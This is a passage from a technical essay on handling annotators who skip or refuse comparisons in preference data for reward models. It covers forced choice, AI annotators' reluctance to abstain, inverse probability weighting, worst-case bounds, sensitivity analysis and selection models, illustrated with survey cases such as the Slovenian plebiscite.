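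Finally, the developer can show the same pair again on another day. People who answer are not perfectly consistent either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues showed more than 400 participants pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions, repeating six pairs in every session. They shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Participants could not abstain, so the study gives a baseline for the consistency of choices but not of abstentions.

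Showing annotators the same pair several times helps separate refusal on principle, which should recur nearly every time, from indifference. An annotator who skips a pair at random half the time has a one in eight chance of skipping it all three times it appears, and a one in 32 chance of skipping it all five times. The main drawback is that participants drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five.

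### The case for forcing a choice

Many developers deliberately leave out the opt-out. The HelpSteer2-Preference team did so because it wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral, and its data give some support for this choice. Wang and colleagues report that annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and that when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences might have gone unrecorded if annotators had had an easy way to declare a tie. However, part of this consistency may come from the rule that ties go to the shorter response.

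Survey research provides stronger evidence. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make the data worse, as it should have if the option mainly helped people who had no opinion. This held whether quality was measured by consistency over time or by how answers responded to a change in the question. The option appealed most to people with less education, people answering secretly instead of aloud, and people who put little effort into the survey. People also chose it more often later in the survey. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that such options may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

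*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), which reassesses what had become conventional wisdom, notes that these experiments used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Professional annotators work under different conditions, and a survey question about public policy rarely offends people the way being asked to price a grave might. Even so, it is plausible that tired annotators will skip more often when skipping is easy.

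The findings also give a reason not to offer an opt-out and then drop the annotators who use it. If less educated annotators abstain more often, dropping them removes more of their opinions from the training data. Forced choice avoids this bias, but it records reluctant, arbitrary and considered answers in the same way, and the kidney and car experiments show how misleading that can be.

A developer can keep the opt-out and measure how much of its use comes from saving effort. The developer can mix in control pairs on dull subjects where one reply is plainly better, such as a correct recipe and one that leaves out the main ingredient. Nobody has a principled reason to skip these, so an annotator who skips many of them is probably saving effort. The developer can also randomise when each topic appears. Suppose the skip rate for recipes rises from 2% in the first hour to 12% in the last, while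 the rate for burial grounds rises from 30% to 40%. Fatigue would explain about ten points of the later burial-ground figure, and the other 30 would need a different explanation. Requiring a reason for each skip also makes skipping a less attractive shortcut, since choosing a reply would be just as quick.

If most free answers favour A but most answers in the forced group favour B, and chance is an unlikely explanation, then at least some abstainers lean towards B. Tired people who would have chosen like everyone else leave the margin unchanged when they skip, and tired people who guess when forced pull the forced group towards an even split, so neither kind can cause the switch. If the majority doesn't switch, some abstainers may still lean towards B, because a forced group that moves only part of the way towards an even split could contain guessers, people who lean towards B, or both.

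The evidence supports forcing a choice on a random minority of comparisons and offering an opt-out on the rest. The forced choices provide answers that Krosnick and colleagues worry an opt-out would lose, while the opt-outs show which comparisons people would rather not judge.

### AI annotators

When a language model replaces the annotator, fatigue and distress are less of a concern, but the model may not abstain when it should. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this on problems with definite answers. In one task, they gave four models a list of someone's stated preferences among 100 items, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. The pair is comparable if a chain of statements connects the two items; otherwise, the correct response is that the preference is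 unknown.

With a free-form prompt and 150 stated preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never acknowledged that a pair was incomparable. It usually picked a winner by comparing how many other items each item beat or lost to. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged incomparable pairs half the time. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B did so almost always, but they also often failed to find an existing chain of preferences, so some of their correct answers came from ending the search early.

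The researchers then turned the question into multiple choice and included the option "not enough information to decide". All four models now recognised every incomparable pair, but three of them did worse on comparable pairs:

| Model | Incomparable pairs, free-form | Incomparable pairs, with option | Comparable pairs, free-form | Comparable pairs, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
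| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The comparable pairs in the table were hard, with a chain of nine steps. In the free-form format, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B made no errors on comparable pairs when the chain had only three steps or the list only 50 statements. Still, the figures for Claude show that an abstention rate can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs are incomparable, that the other 900 are as hard as those in the table, and that every error on those 900 is an abstention. Claude would then abstain about 700 times, and only one abstention in seven would be correct. Without the option to abstain, the log would show a winner for every pair, including the 100 incomparable ones.

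In another task, the models had to say which of two bundles a person would prefer, given only a ranking of the individual items. When neither bundle was better item by item, all four models nearly always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when the other contained more than 20 items. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions didn't reliably fix the problem. These tasks test whether a model can infer someone else's preferences, which is different from judging two replies, but an AI annotator often has to do something similar when it applies a developer's guidelines to cases they don't settle.

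In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models kidney allocation questions from McElfresh and colleagues, with the option to flip a coin. The models seldom chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" changed the abstention rate for some models, but all of them still rarely abstained.

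The researchers also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. None of these models flipped a coin before training. Afterwards they did, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the people's flips. These figures may overstate the models' failure, because the models saw a description of the patients but not of the person deciding. If 30% of people would flip a coin for a given pair, a model that flipped at exactly that rate would still disagree with the person on 70% of its flips. A fairer test would compare the models' abstention rates with people's on pairs that many people have judged.

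Randomised formats are easier to run with AI annotators. A developer can show the same model the same pair in separate conversations, with and without the option to abstain, and so doesn't need two comparable groups. The developer can use control pairs with a known answer to measure how often the model abstains wrongly, and pairs that the guidelines leave open to measure how often it picks a winner when it should abstain. Both error rates should be reported for each new model or prompt, since the four models above differed so much. The dataset should also record whether a person or a model gave each answer. Otherwise, abstentions on selling burial grounds could disappear because the developer switched to AI annotators, even if people's views on the subject hadn't changed.

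## Reweighting the answers and bounding what is missing

A developer who has only an old log of answers and skips can't randomise the opt-out, but can still reweight the answers so that annotators who answered represent similar ones who abstained. The developer can then calculate how wrong the result would be if the abstainers would have answered differently.

### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting counts an answer more heavily if it comes from the kind of annotator who seldom answers. If one in six such annotators answers, each of their answers counts six times, to make up for the five people who abstained. The procedure has four steps:

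1. List every comparison that an annotator saw, with $R = 1$ for an answer and $R = 0$ for an abstention.
2. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts $R$ from observed features $Z$. These can describe the annotator and the session as well as the prompt and the replies.
3. Give each answered comparison the weight $w_i = 1/\hat\pi(Z_i)$, where $\hat\pi(Z_i)$ is its predicted chance of getting an answer.
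4. Refit the reward model with the weights in the loss.

The weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i:R_i=1} w_i}\sum_{i:R_i=1} w_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

Weighting removes the bias if the answers are missing at random (MAR) given $Z$, and if the predicted chances are right. Among annotators with the same $Z$, the chance of answering then cancels:

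$$E\!\left[\frac{R\,Y}{\pi(Z)} \,\Big|\, Z\right] = \frac{P(R=1 \mid Z)\,P(Y=1 \mid Z)}{\pi(Z)} = P(Y=1 \mid Z)$$

In the burial-ground example, 60 of the 100 annotators hold the site sacred, and 50 of those 60 refuse to answer. Only one in six of them answers, so each of their answers gets a weight of 6. The other 40 annotators all answer, so their answers each get a weight of 1.

| | Weight | Chose A | Chose B | Weighted A | Weighted B |
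|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the site sacred | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| Do not | 1 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | | 32 | 18 | 42 | 58 |

Weighting brings A's share down from 64% to 42%, and the reward margin from +0.58 to −0.32.

This works only because the log records who holds the site sacred. If $Z$ contained just the prompt and the replies, all 50 answers would get a weight of 2 and A would still have 64%. Such weights restore the influence of rarely answered prompts on the overall loss, which offsets some of the missing coverage, but they don't change the margin on any one prompt. Demographic variables may explain little, so an annotator's answers to related comparisons could be more useful to include in $Z$.

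Now suppose that none of the 50 refusers would have chosen A. The true share is then 32%, but the weighted estimate is still 42%, because the recorded answers and the predicted chances of answering haven't changed. A better model of who answers wouldn't help, because sacred-holders do answer one time in six, as predicted. The error comes from assuming that the ten who answered are typical of the other 50.

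Weights are much safer when the developer sets the probabilities. Suppose the developer picks ten of the 50 refusers at random and asks which reply they would choose if they had to, and all ten answer. Each answer has a weight of 5 by design. If two choose A, the estimate is 42%, and if none do, it is 32%. Follow-up questions can therefore distinguish the two cases, though only roughly with ten answers.

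### When almost everyone refuses

Weights grow without limit as the chance of an answer falls toward zero. Suppose that 58 of the 60 sacred-holders refuse, so the remaining two get a weight of 30 each. A's estimated share is then 30% if both choose B, 60% if they split, and 90% if both choose A. When each has a 20% chance of choosing A, these results occur 64%, 32% and 4% of the time. The estimates average 42%, which is the true share, but none is within ten points of it, and 36% of the time the estimate puts A ahead when B is.

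The problem is familiar from recommender systems, where *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) notes that estimators of this type often have high variance. A standard check is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

With 50 refusals, the 50 remaining answers provide about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. With 58 refusals, the 42 remaining answers provide about as much as five. Even with 50 refusals, the 95% interval for A's share runs from roughly 26% to 58%, because the estimate depends so heavily on ten people's answers.

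A developer can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the estimate depends less on the two remaining sacred-holders, ranging from 50% to 83%, but its average is 57% instead of 42%. If all 60 refuse, there are no answers to weight, and the developer has to collect new ones or use answers from other prompts.

### Weighting in preference and reward learning

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, apply inverse probability weighting to pairwise comparisons with a logistic model much like Bradley-Terry. They start from the observation that a comparison between two products gets recorded only if the customer came across both. Each product $j$ has a chance $\pi_j$ of being observable, which depends on its attributes, and the chance for a pair is the product of the two:

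$$\pi_{jj'} = \pi_j\,\pi_{j'}$$

If a well-known wine has a chance of 0.5 and an obscure one 0.1, the chance for the pair is 0.05 and its weight is 20. A pair of well-known wines has a weight of only 4. Chen and colleagues estimate the chances from which pairs appear in the data, and then maximise

$$\sum_{(i,j,j')} \frac{1}{\hat\pi_{jj'}}\log\sigma(u_{ij} - u_{ij'}) - \kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

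Here $u_{ij}$ is customer $i$'s utility from product $j$, and the last term penalises large parameters. The method samples training comparisons in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying the loss by the weight. A reward-model developer could do the same to avoid very large single updates, though training would then repeatedly use the same few comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine retailer in Taiwan. The model grouped wines by region, grape and price, and treated customers who had bought from one group but not another as preferring the first. The researchers held out one random weekday from each week and tried to predict which new groups customers would buy from. The model's top recommendation was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for recommending the most popular group. Its top ten recommendations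 covered 9.1% of customers' new purchases, compared with 7.6%.

The main comparison doesn't show that the weighting caused these gains, because it has no unweighted version of the same model. It includes one version with only product attributes and another with only the hidden factors that capture similarities between customers. Both did worse than the popularity list, so most of the gain probably comes from combining the attributes with the hidden factors.

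The method also corrects for exposure, which is a different problem from refusal. A customer who never came across a wine hasn't reacted to it, so exposure plausibly depends on the wine's attributes and not on the customer's taste. But an annotator who skips the burial-ground comparison has read both replies and may have skipped it because of something in one of them. Multiplying two separate chances also fits taboo trade-offs poorly, because people may readily compare one sacred good with another, or one sum of money with another, and refuse only to compare a sacred good with money.

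Even for wine, exposure and taste are hard to separate. The model counts a pair of groups as observed when a customer has bought from only one of them, so a group can look highly visible just because people like it.

Other work combines the weights with a model that predicts the missing answers. If $\hat q(Z)$ is the predicted chance of choosing A, the doubly robust estimate of A's share among $n$ annotators is

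$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(Z_i) + \frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(Z_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat q(Z_i)\big)\right]$$

The estimate starts with a prediction for everyone and corrects it with the weighted errors on those who answered. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) explains the name by noting that the estimator remains consistent if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose a crude model predicts 64% for all 100 annotators. The weighted errors add up to −22, which lowers the estimate by 22 percentage points to 42%. But the estimate would still be 42% if none of the refusers would choose A, because the predictions and the weights are both based only on people who answered.

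A developer might ask an AI judge to label the refused comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) explains that such labels can be wrong when the judge's preference probabilities differ from people's, and uses human labels to correct them. Refused comparisons have no human labels, so any correction must come from the answered ones, which again assumes that people who refused resemble those who answered.

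Several recent methods with similar names deal with other problems and do not make a pipeline robust to abstentions. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights comparisons because the language model's responses change during training, so the original comparisons become less representative. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) protects against errors in the preference model or the reference model.

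Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing answers that are missing not at random (MNAR) in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They study feedback such as copying a response, which only some satisfied users give. They simulated this by hiding some of the known positive ratings in three datasets, so that the chance of feedback depended on the true preference. The table shows $R^2$, the share of variation in the true preferences that each reward model explained on intact test data.

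| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |

Each correction did worse than no correction on at least one dataset. But these versions treated every response without feedback as disliked. Weighting can't repair that error, which wouldn't arise with comparisons because annotators record choices for both A and B. A method that modelled preference and feedback together did better on all three datasets, with $R^2$ between 0.31 and 0.79.

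### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski championed the more cautious approach of working out what the data imply without assuming anything about the missing answers. A's share is 32% if none of the 50 refusers would choose it and 82% if all of them would. The true share must lie between these worst-case bounds, so the reward margin lies between −0.75 and +1.52 and could have either sign.

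In general, if a share $a$ of everyone who saw the pair chose A and a share $s$ abstained, then

$$a \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; a + s$$

The width of the interval equals the abstention rate, and recruiting more annotators doesn't shrink it. Sampling error aside, the sign of the preference is certain only if one reply has more votes than the other reply and the abstentions combined. If 60 annotators choose A, 30 choose B and 10 abstain, A is ahead whichever reply the abstainers prefer. An auditor can check this for every pair in a few lines of code and concentrate on the pairs that fail.

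The bounds also avoid treating comparisons with missing outcomes as ties, which is an easy mistake to make with half-votes. *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026), which deals with pairwise comparisons between the subjects of a study, warns that this can bias the results. Half-votes give A 57% here, which is inside the bounds, but nothing in the data favours that figure over 42% or 75%.

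If some of the annotators who refused to answer have no preference, the bounds describe only the results a forced choice could have produced, assuming the other 50 would have given the same answers.

Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption. For example, a developer might assume that refusers are no more likely to favor naming a price than the sacred-holders who answered. At most ten of the 50 refusers would then choose A, A's share would lie between 32% and 42%, and B would be ahead. The assumption is reasonable if people refuse because they object more strongly than those who answered. It fails if the strongest objectors answer so that they can vote against A, while people with milder views skip.

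### Finding where the sign flips

A sensitivity analysis replaces that yes-or-no assumption with a scale. Let $\gamma$ be the odds that a refuser would choose A, divided by the same odds for similar people who answered. Two of the ten sacred-holders who answered chose A, so if $p$ is the share of refusers who would choose A,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma \times \frac{0.2}{0.8}, \qquad \text{A's share among everyone} = 0.32 + 0.50\,p$$

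Weighting assumes that $\gamma = 1$, and the worst-case bounds let it take any value.

| $\gamma$ | Refusers who would choose A | Everyone who would choose A | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 38% | −0.51 |
| 1 | 20% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 2.25 | 36% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 57% | +0.28 |
| 7.1 | 64% | 64% | +0.58 |
| No limit | 100% | 82% | +1.52 |

The sign flips at $\gamma = 2.25$. Deleting the refusals gives the right margin only if $\gamma$ is about 7, which would mean that sacred-holders who refuse to compare the replies are far more willing to see the land priced than those who agree to compare them. That is hard to believe, so the analysis is a good argument against deleting the refusals, though it can't show that 42% is correct.

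It is less clear whether B is ahead. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, about 29% of the coin flips would have gone to the less popular patient, compared with 11% of the decided answers, an odds ratio of about 3.2. Some of that gap may come from guessing, but a ratio of 3.2 here would put A ahead with 54%. The 20% estimate for similar people also rests on ten answers, so the developer should repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If plausible values of $\gamma$ lie on both sides of the value at which the lead changes, it is sensible to report that the sign is unknown and use the methods in the previous section to collect some of the refusers' choices.

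### The Slovenian plebiscite as a test

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because the missing answers stay missing. The Slovenian survey described earlier is an exception, because the plebiscite took place soon afterwards, in December 1990. The survey asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession from Yugoslavia and whether they would attend the plebiscite. Staying at home counted as a "no", so researchers needed to estimate the share who would both attend and vote for independence.

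Rubin, Stern and Vehovar analysed the "don't know" answers in 1995. In *An Integrated Sensitivity Analysis of the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey Data*, Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues compared their estimates with the worst-case bounds and the result. The last column below shows how far each estimate is from the result.

| Method | Attend and vote "yes" | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete anyone with a missing answer to any of the three questions | 92.8% | +4.3 |
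| Delete anyone with a missing answer on independence or attendance | 92.9% | +4.4 |
| MAR, using two questions | 89.2% | +0.7 |
| MAR, using three questions | 88.3% | −0.2 |
| MNAR | 78.2% | −10.3 |
| Worst-case bounds | 69.4% to 90.5% | |
| Plebiscite | 88.5% | |

The MNAR model assumed that whether people answered a question depended on their answer to that question but not on their answers to the others. Its error was more than twice that of deletion, even though the assumption seems reasonable for "don't know" responses.

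Of the 2,074 people, 1,439 said "yes" to both independence and attendance, which gives the lower bound. Another 439 could have been "yes" voters, because they answered "don't know" to one or both questions and "no" to neither. Adding them gives the upper bound. Deletion produced estimates above the upper bound because it discarded 86 people who said "no" to one question and "don't know" to the other, and who therefore counted as "no" votes. With a single comparison between two replies, deletion always gives a share inside the bounds, so an auditor can't rely on an out-of-bounds estimate to reveal a problem.

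The later paper *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* (Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues, 2009) compares nine models that make different assumptions about who says "don't know". Their estimates run from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the models reproduce the observed counts perfectly but give estimates of 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. The lowest of these four comes from a model where nonresponse to each question depends on the answer to that question, and the highest from one where it depends on the answer to the other question. So an MNAR model can be nearly right, but the fit to the data doesn't show which one.

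Beunckens and colleagues also construct a MAR counterpart for each model, which fits the observed data exactly as well as the original. All nine counterparts give an estimate of about 89.2%. Because each pair fits equally well, no test can separate MAR from MNAR in general. Beunckens and colleagues therefore advise caution about Rubin, Stern and Vehovar's conclusion that the success of their MAR estimates suggests MAR is plausible in similar surveys.

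They do find other grounds for distrusting the lowest estimates. In the three most pessimistic models, adding or removing a single respondent in a small group, such as the 16 people who favoured independence but did not plan to attend, could noticeably change the parameters. Checking the answers a model fills in also helps. Of the 159 people who planned to attend but said "don't know" about independence, the model with the 76.4% estimate implies that about 156 opposed it, while its MAR counterpart implies about 11. A developer should likewise check the choices that a model of abstention implies for refusers before trusting it.

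Sadinle and Reiter varied an odds ratio much like $\gamma$. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar had suggested that opponents of independence might say "don't know" more often because their position was unpopular. When Sadinle and Reiter built this assumption into their model, the estimates moved away from the result. Of the values they tried, the closest match came when opponents' odds of answering "don't know" to the independence question were about 0.007 times supporters' odds. They present this only as an illustration, because opinion shifted during the survey. Still, it is a reason to be wary of persuasive stories about which way abstainers lean, including the one that people who refuse to price a burial ground must favour reply B.

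The plebiscite is the main evidence that a wrong MNAR model can do worse than MAR, but it is one survey with a lopsided result. About three-quarters of respondents answered both main questions, compared with half of the annotators in the burial-ground example. Even the lower bound was well above 50%, so any way of handling the missing answers would have predicted the right winner.

The MAR models could also use related answers from many of the people with missing answers. Someone who said "don't know" about independence might have answered the closely related question about secession. An annotator who refuses a comparison usually gives no related answer. A developer could collect one by asking annotators to mark each reply separately as acceptable or unacceptable, since a person who won't compare two replies about a grave may still say that one of them is wrong. Weighting could then match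 refusers with annotators who marked the replies the same way and did compare them.

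## Modelling the decision to answer together with the choice

Weighting treats annotators who abstain as if they would have chosen like similar annotators who answered. A selection model is instead meant to estimate how the two groups differ. It models the decision to answer and the choice of reply together and allows their unobserved causes to be related.

### Two equations and a correlation

In the usual version, each annotator has two hidden scores, one for willingness to answer and one for leaning towards reply A:

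$$R = 1 \;\text{ if }\; a + u > 0, \qquad\qquad Y = 1 \;\text{ if }\; m + v > 0$$

Here $a$ and $m$ depend on what the developer has observed, such as the prompt, the replies and the annotator's past answers, while $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else. In the model, $u$ and $v$ each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is $\rho$.

If $\rho$ is positive, annotators who lean towards A more than their observed features suggest are also more likely to answer. The recorded answers then overstate support for A, and the learned reward margin is too high. If $\rho$ is negative, the margin is too low. If $\rho$ is zero, the answers are missing at random (MAR) given the features in the model, and fitting the choice equation to the recorded answers alone gives the right margin.

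The best-known method of this kind is the two-step procedure that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The analyst first fits a model of who answers, then uses it to calculate a correction term for each person who did, and adds that term to a linear regression for the outcome. This suits a continuous outcome such as an amount of money. For a choice between A and B, the developer needs a probit model with selection, which estimates both equations at once by maximum likelihood. Each comparison contributes one of three probabilities:

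$$P(\text{answers, A}) = \Phi_2(m, a; \rho), \qquad P(\text{answers, B}) = \Phi_2(-m, a; -\rho), \qquad P(\text{abstains}) = \Phi(-a)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi_2$ is its two-variable version. In a reward model, $m$ would be the difference between the two rewards on a probit scale, and an abstention would add a term to the loss instead of being discarded. The developer can compare $m$ with an ordinary margin by taking the log-odds of $\Phi(m)$, the share that would choose A.

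In the burial-ground example, 32 annotators chose A, 18 chose B and 50 refused. Every row of this table reproduces those counts exactly:

| $\rho$ | Everyone who would choose A | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 82% | +1.52 |
| −0.43 | 75% | +1.10 |
| 0 | 64% | +0.58 |
| 0.43 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 42% | −0.32 |
| 1 | 32% | −0.75 |

The extreme values of $\rho$ reproduce the worst-case bounds. With one pair and no other information, the likelihood is therefore flat in $\rho$, so any value the software returns for it is arbitrary.

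In preference data, unlike in surveys, swapping which reply is labelled A reverses the sign of $\rho$. If the pipeline assigns labels at random, a single $\rho$ estimated for the whole dataset will be near zero even when refusal is strongly related to preference. The developer therefore has to assign the labels by content, for example by always giving the label A to the reply that names a price, and then estimate a separate $\rho$ for each kind of prompt.

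### Something that changes who answers

To estimate $\rho$ credibly, the developer needs a variable that changes people's willingness to answer without changing what they would choose. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction, because the variable enters the equation for answering but not the one for the choice. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) calls such a variable a response instrument and recommends randomising it. For example, pollsters in Wisconsin in 2022 offered a randomly selected group of adults $30 to respond.

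Suppose a developer shows the burial-ground comparison to two random groups of 100 annotators. One group sees a large skip button, and the other has to open a menu to find it.

| | Choose A | Choose B | Abstain | A's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large button | 32 | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| Button in a menu | 38 | 33 | 29 | 54% |

Because the groups were assigned at random, they should split the same way if everyone answered. Moving the button produced 6 more answers for A and 15 more for B. The people who answered only because the button moved therefore lean towards B, and on that basis the model predicts that those who still abstain also lean towards B.

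To get a number out of this, assume that the menu multiplies the odds of answering by the same factor for people who would choose A and people who would choose B. If $p$ is the share of everyone who would choose A, then

$$\frac{0.38/(p-0.38)}{0.32/(p-0.32)} = \frac{0.33/(0.67-p)}{0.18/(0.82-p)}$$

The solution is $p = 0.42$, with a factor of about 2.9. The probit model gives 41%. So the developer can estimate the preferences of people who never answer without forcing anybody to choose. But the estimate is imprecise. Even with 1,000 annotators in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 49%.

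The assumption of a common factor is essential. Bailey states it as the condition that the instrument's effect on response must not depend on the outcome. Suppose the true share is still 42%, but the menu triples the odds of answering for people who would choose A and raises them by only half for people who would choose B. The second group would then record about 38 answers for A and 23 for B, and the same equation would give 56%, wrongly putting A ahead. Bailey gives the extreme case of an instrument that draws only Joe Biden's supporters into a poll. The model could then adjust his estimated support upward, as if the poll had underestimated it, and might do worse than a method that assumes MAR.

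An annotation project could randomise several things, and each could fail in its own way.

Pay is an obvious candidate for the instrument. The developer could pay some annotators the full rate for a skip and others half, since the rate should not affect anyone's view of burial grounds. But pay probably influences annotators who see a routine valuation question more than those who see a desecration, and the model rules out that kind of interaction. Some annotators might also answer carelessly to avoid losing pay, in which case the instrument would change the recorded choices as well as the decision to answer.

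Changing the prominence of the skip button is less likely to offend anyone. However, it will mostly affect people who skip out of habit or tiredness, because someone who refuses on principle will look for the button. If the button were less prominent, the extra answers would come mostly from habitual or tired skippers, and the model would use them to predict the choices of people who refuse on principle.

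Requiring a written reason for each skip would probably have a larger effect, but writing down an objection may make the annotator feel it more strongly. Some people who would have chosen A might then choose B.

The developer can partly check for such effects on comparisons that almost nobody skips. If paying half for skips changes which of two recipes people choose, for example, it affects more than the decision to answer. An instrument that passes this check could still affect choices on contested prompts.

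The instrument also has to affect whether annotators answer. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, studied a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Its designers had randomised an advance postcard, the title, the questionnaire version and whether the prepaid cash was visible. None of these had a discernible overall effect on response, so Li and colleagues couldn't use them as instruments. A developer could check for the same problem by running a pilot on a few hundred skipped comparisons.

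Bailey applied randomised instruments to a 2019 survey of US adults. In the Midwest, the resulting estimate of support for Donald Trump was 10 points higher than the one from conventional weighting. Among Republicans, estimated support for tax cuts was lower than in the weighted data. But there is no official count to check presidential approval against, and Bailey warns that such a gap could come from a flawed instrument as well as from answers missing not at random (MNAR).

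Selection models can produce estimates without an instrument by relying on the assumed shapes of the two equations. Beppu, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Identification enhanced generalised linear model estimation with nonignorable missing outcomes*, work out when this is possible if response follows a logistic model. For a normally distributed outcome, the model has a unique solution if, as some continuous feature changes, the recorded outcomes follow a curve and the log-odds of responding follow a straight line. If both follow straight lines, a unique solution isn't guaranteed. Part of the appeal is that analysts can check the curve in the recorded data, whereas a suitable instrument is hard to find there. They still have to assume the straight line, and Bailey notes that MNAR models tend to perform poorly without an instrument.

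### Asking again

Repeated requests offer another way to learn about people who don't answer. Survey organisations usually record how many attempts each response took, and statisticians call these records callback data. In the election survey that Li and colleagues analysed, 1,312 people responded to the first invitation, 495 to the second, and 2,085 never responded. Reported turnout was 87.9% in the first group and 81.9% in the second. The official figures imply that turnout was about 42% among those who never responded.

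Turnout among people who never responded was only about half that of people who responded late, so late responders are a poor stand-in for them. Li and colleagues instead assume that, among people with the same observed characteristics, voting multiplies the odds of responding to the first invitation by the same factor as it multiplies the odds of responding to the second among those who haven't yet responded. Together with census data on demographics, this assumption is enough to identify turnout.

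| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Delete nonrespondents | 86.2% |
| Adjust for demographics, assuming MAR | 80.6% |
| Treat nonrespondents like late respondents | 84.2% |
| Assume a stable relationship | 66.5% |
| Official turnout | 66.4% |

This result is impressive, though its 95% interval runs from 54.8% to 78.1%, and another estimator based on the same assumption gave 61.1%. The method improved the estimate of Trump's vote share much less, from 41.6% with deletion to 42.8%, when the official share was 46.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the relationship between response and support for Trump varied with region and party, variables they could not include.

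An annotation project could do something similar by returning a skipped comparison to the same annotator a few days later, except when the annotator left through the distress exit. Suppose that 50 of 100 annotators skip the burial-ground comparison, and that on the second request five of them choose A, five choose B and 40 skip again. Let $x$ be the number of those 40 who would choose A. The stable relationship requires

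$$\frac{32/(5+x)}{18/(45-x)} = \frac{5/x}{5/(40-x)}$$

This gives $x \approx 4.9$, so A's share among everyone is again 42%. Treating the 40 like the ten who answered late would give 57%.

However, if one of the ten late answers had gone the other way, making it six for A and four for B, the estimate would have been 54%. A developer would need far more than ten late answers, and would probably have to pool many similar prompts to get them.

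The assumption is also doubtful when people skip for different reasons. Li and colleagues note that it may fail if the population contains distinct types, such as people who always respond to the first request. A second request to annotators will get answers from many of those who were tired but few of those who object on principle, so the relationship between leaning towards B and refusing could be much stronger the second time. Li and colleagues recommend checking how the estimate changes when the factor differs between requests. Reason codes would also help, because the developer could analyse principled refusals separately.

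### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

An analyst can't choose between MAR and MNAR by fitting a model of each kind and keeping the one that fits better. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) show why in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Any fitted MNAR model has one part that describes the observed answers and who gave them, and another that describes what the missing answers would have been. Only the first part affects the fit, so an analyst can replace the second with what MAR implies without changing the fit.

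For the burial ground, an MNAR model might imply that 10 of the 50 refusers would choose A, while its MAR counterpart implies that 32 would. Both models predict 32 answers for A, 18 for B and 50 refusals. Beunckens and colleagues built their MAR counterparts for the Slovenian survey this way.

Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) show in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that the general recipe, which fills each gap from the fitted model's overall distribution, gives a truly MAR result only if the filling-in leaves that distribution unchanged. This qualification doesn't change the practical conclusion for preference data, because choices between replies have a finite number of possible values. For such data, earlier work had already shown that every set of observed data has a MAR model that reproduces it, provided the analyst puts no restrictions on the complete data.

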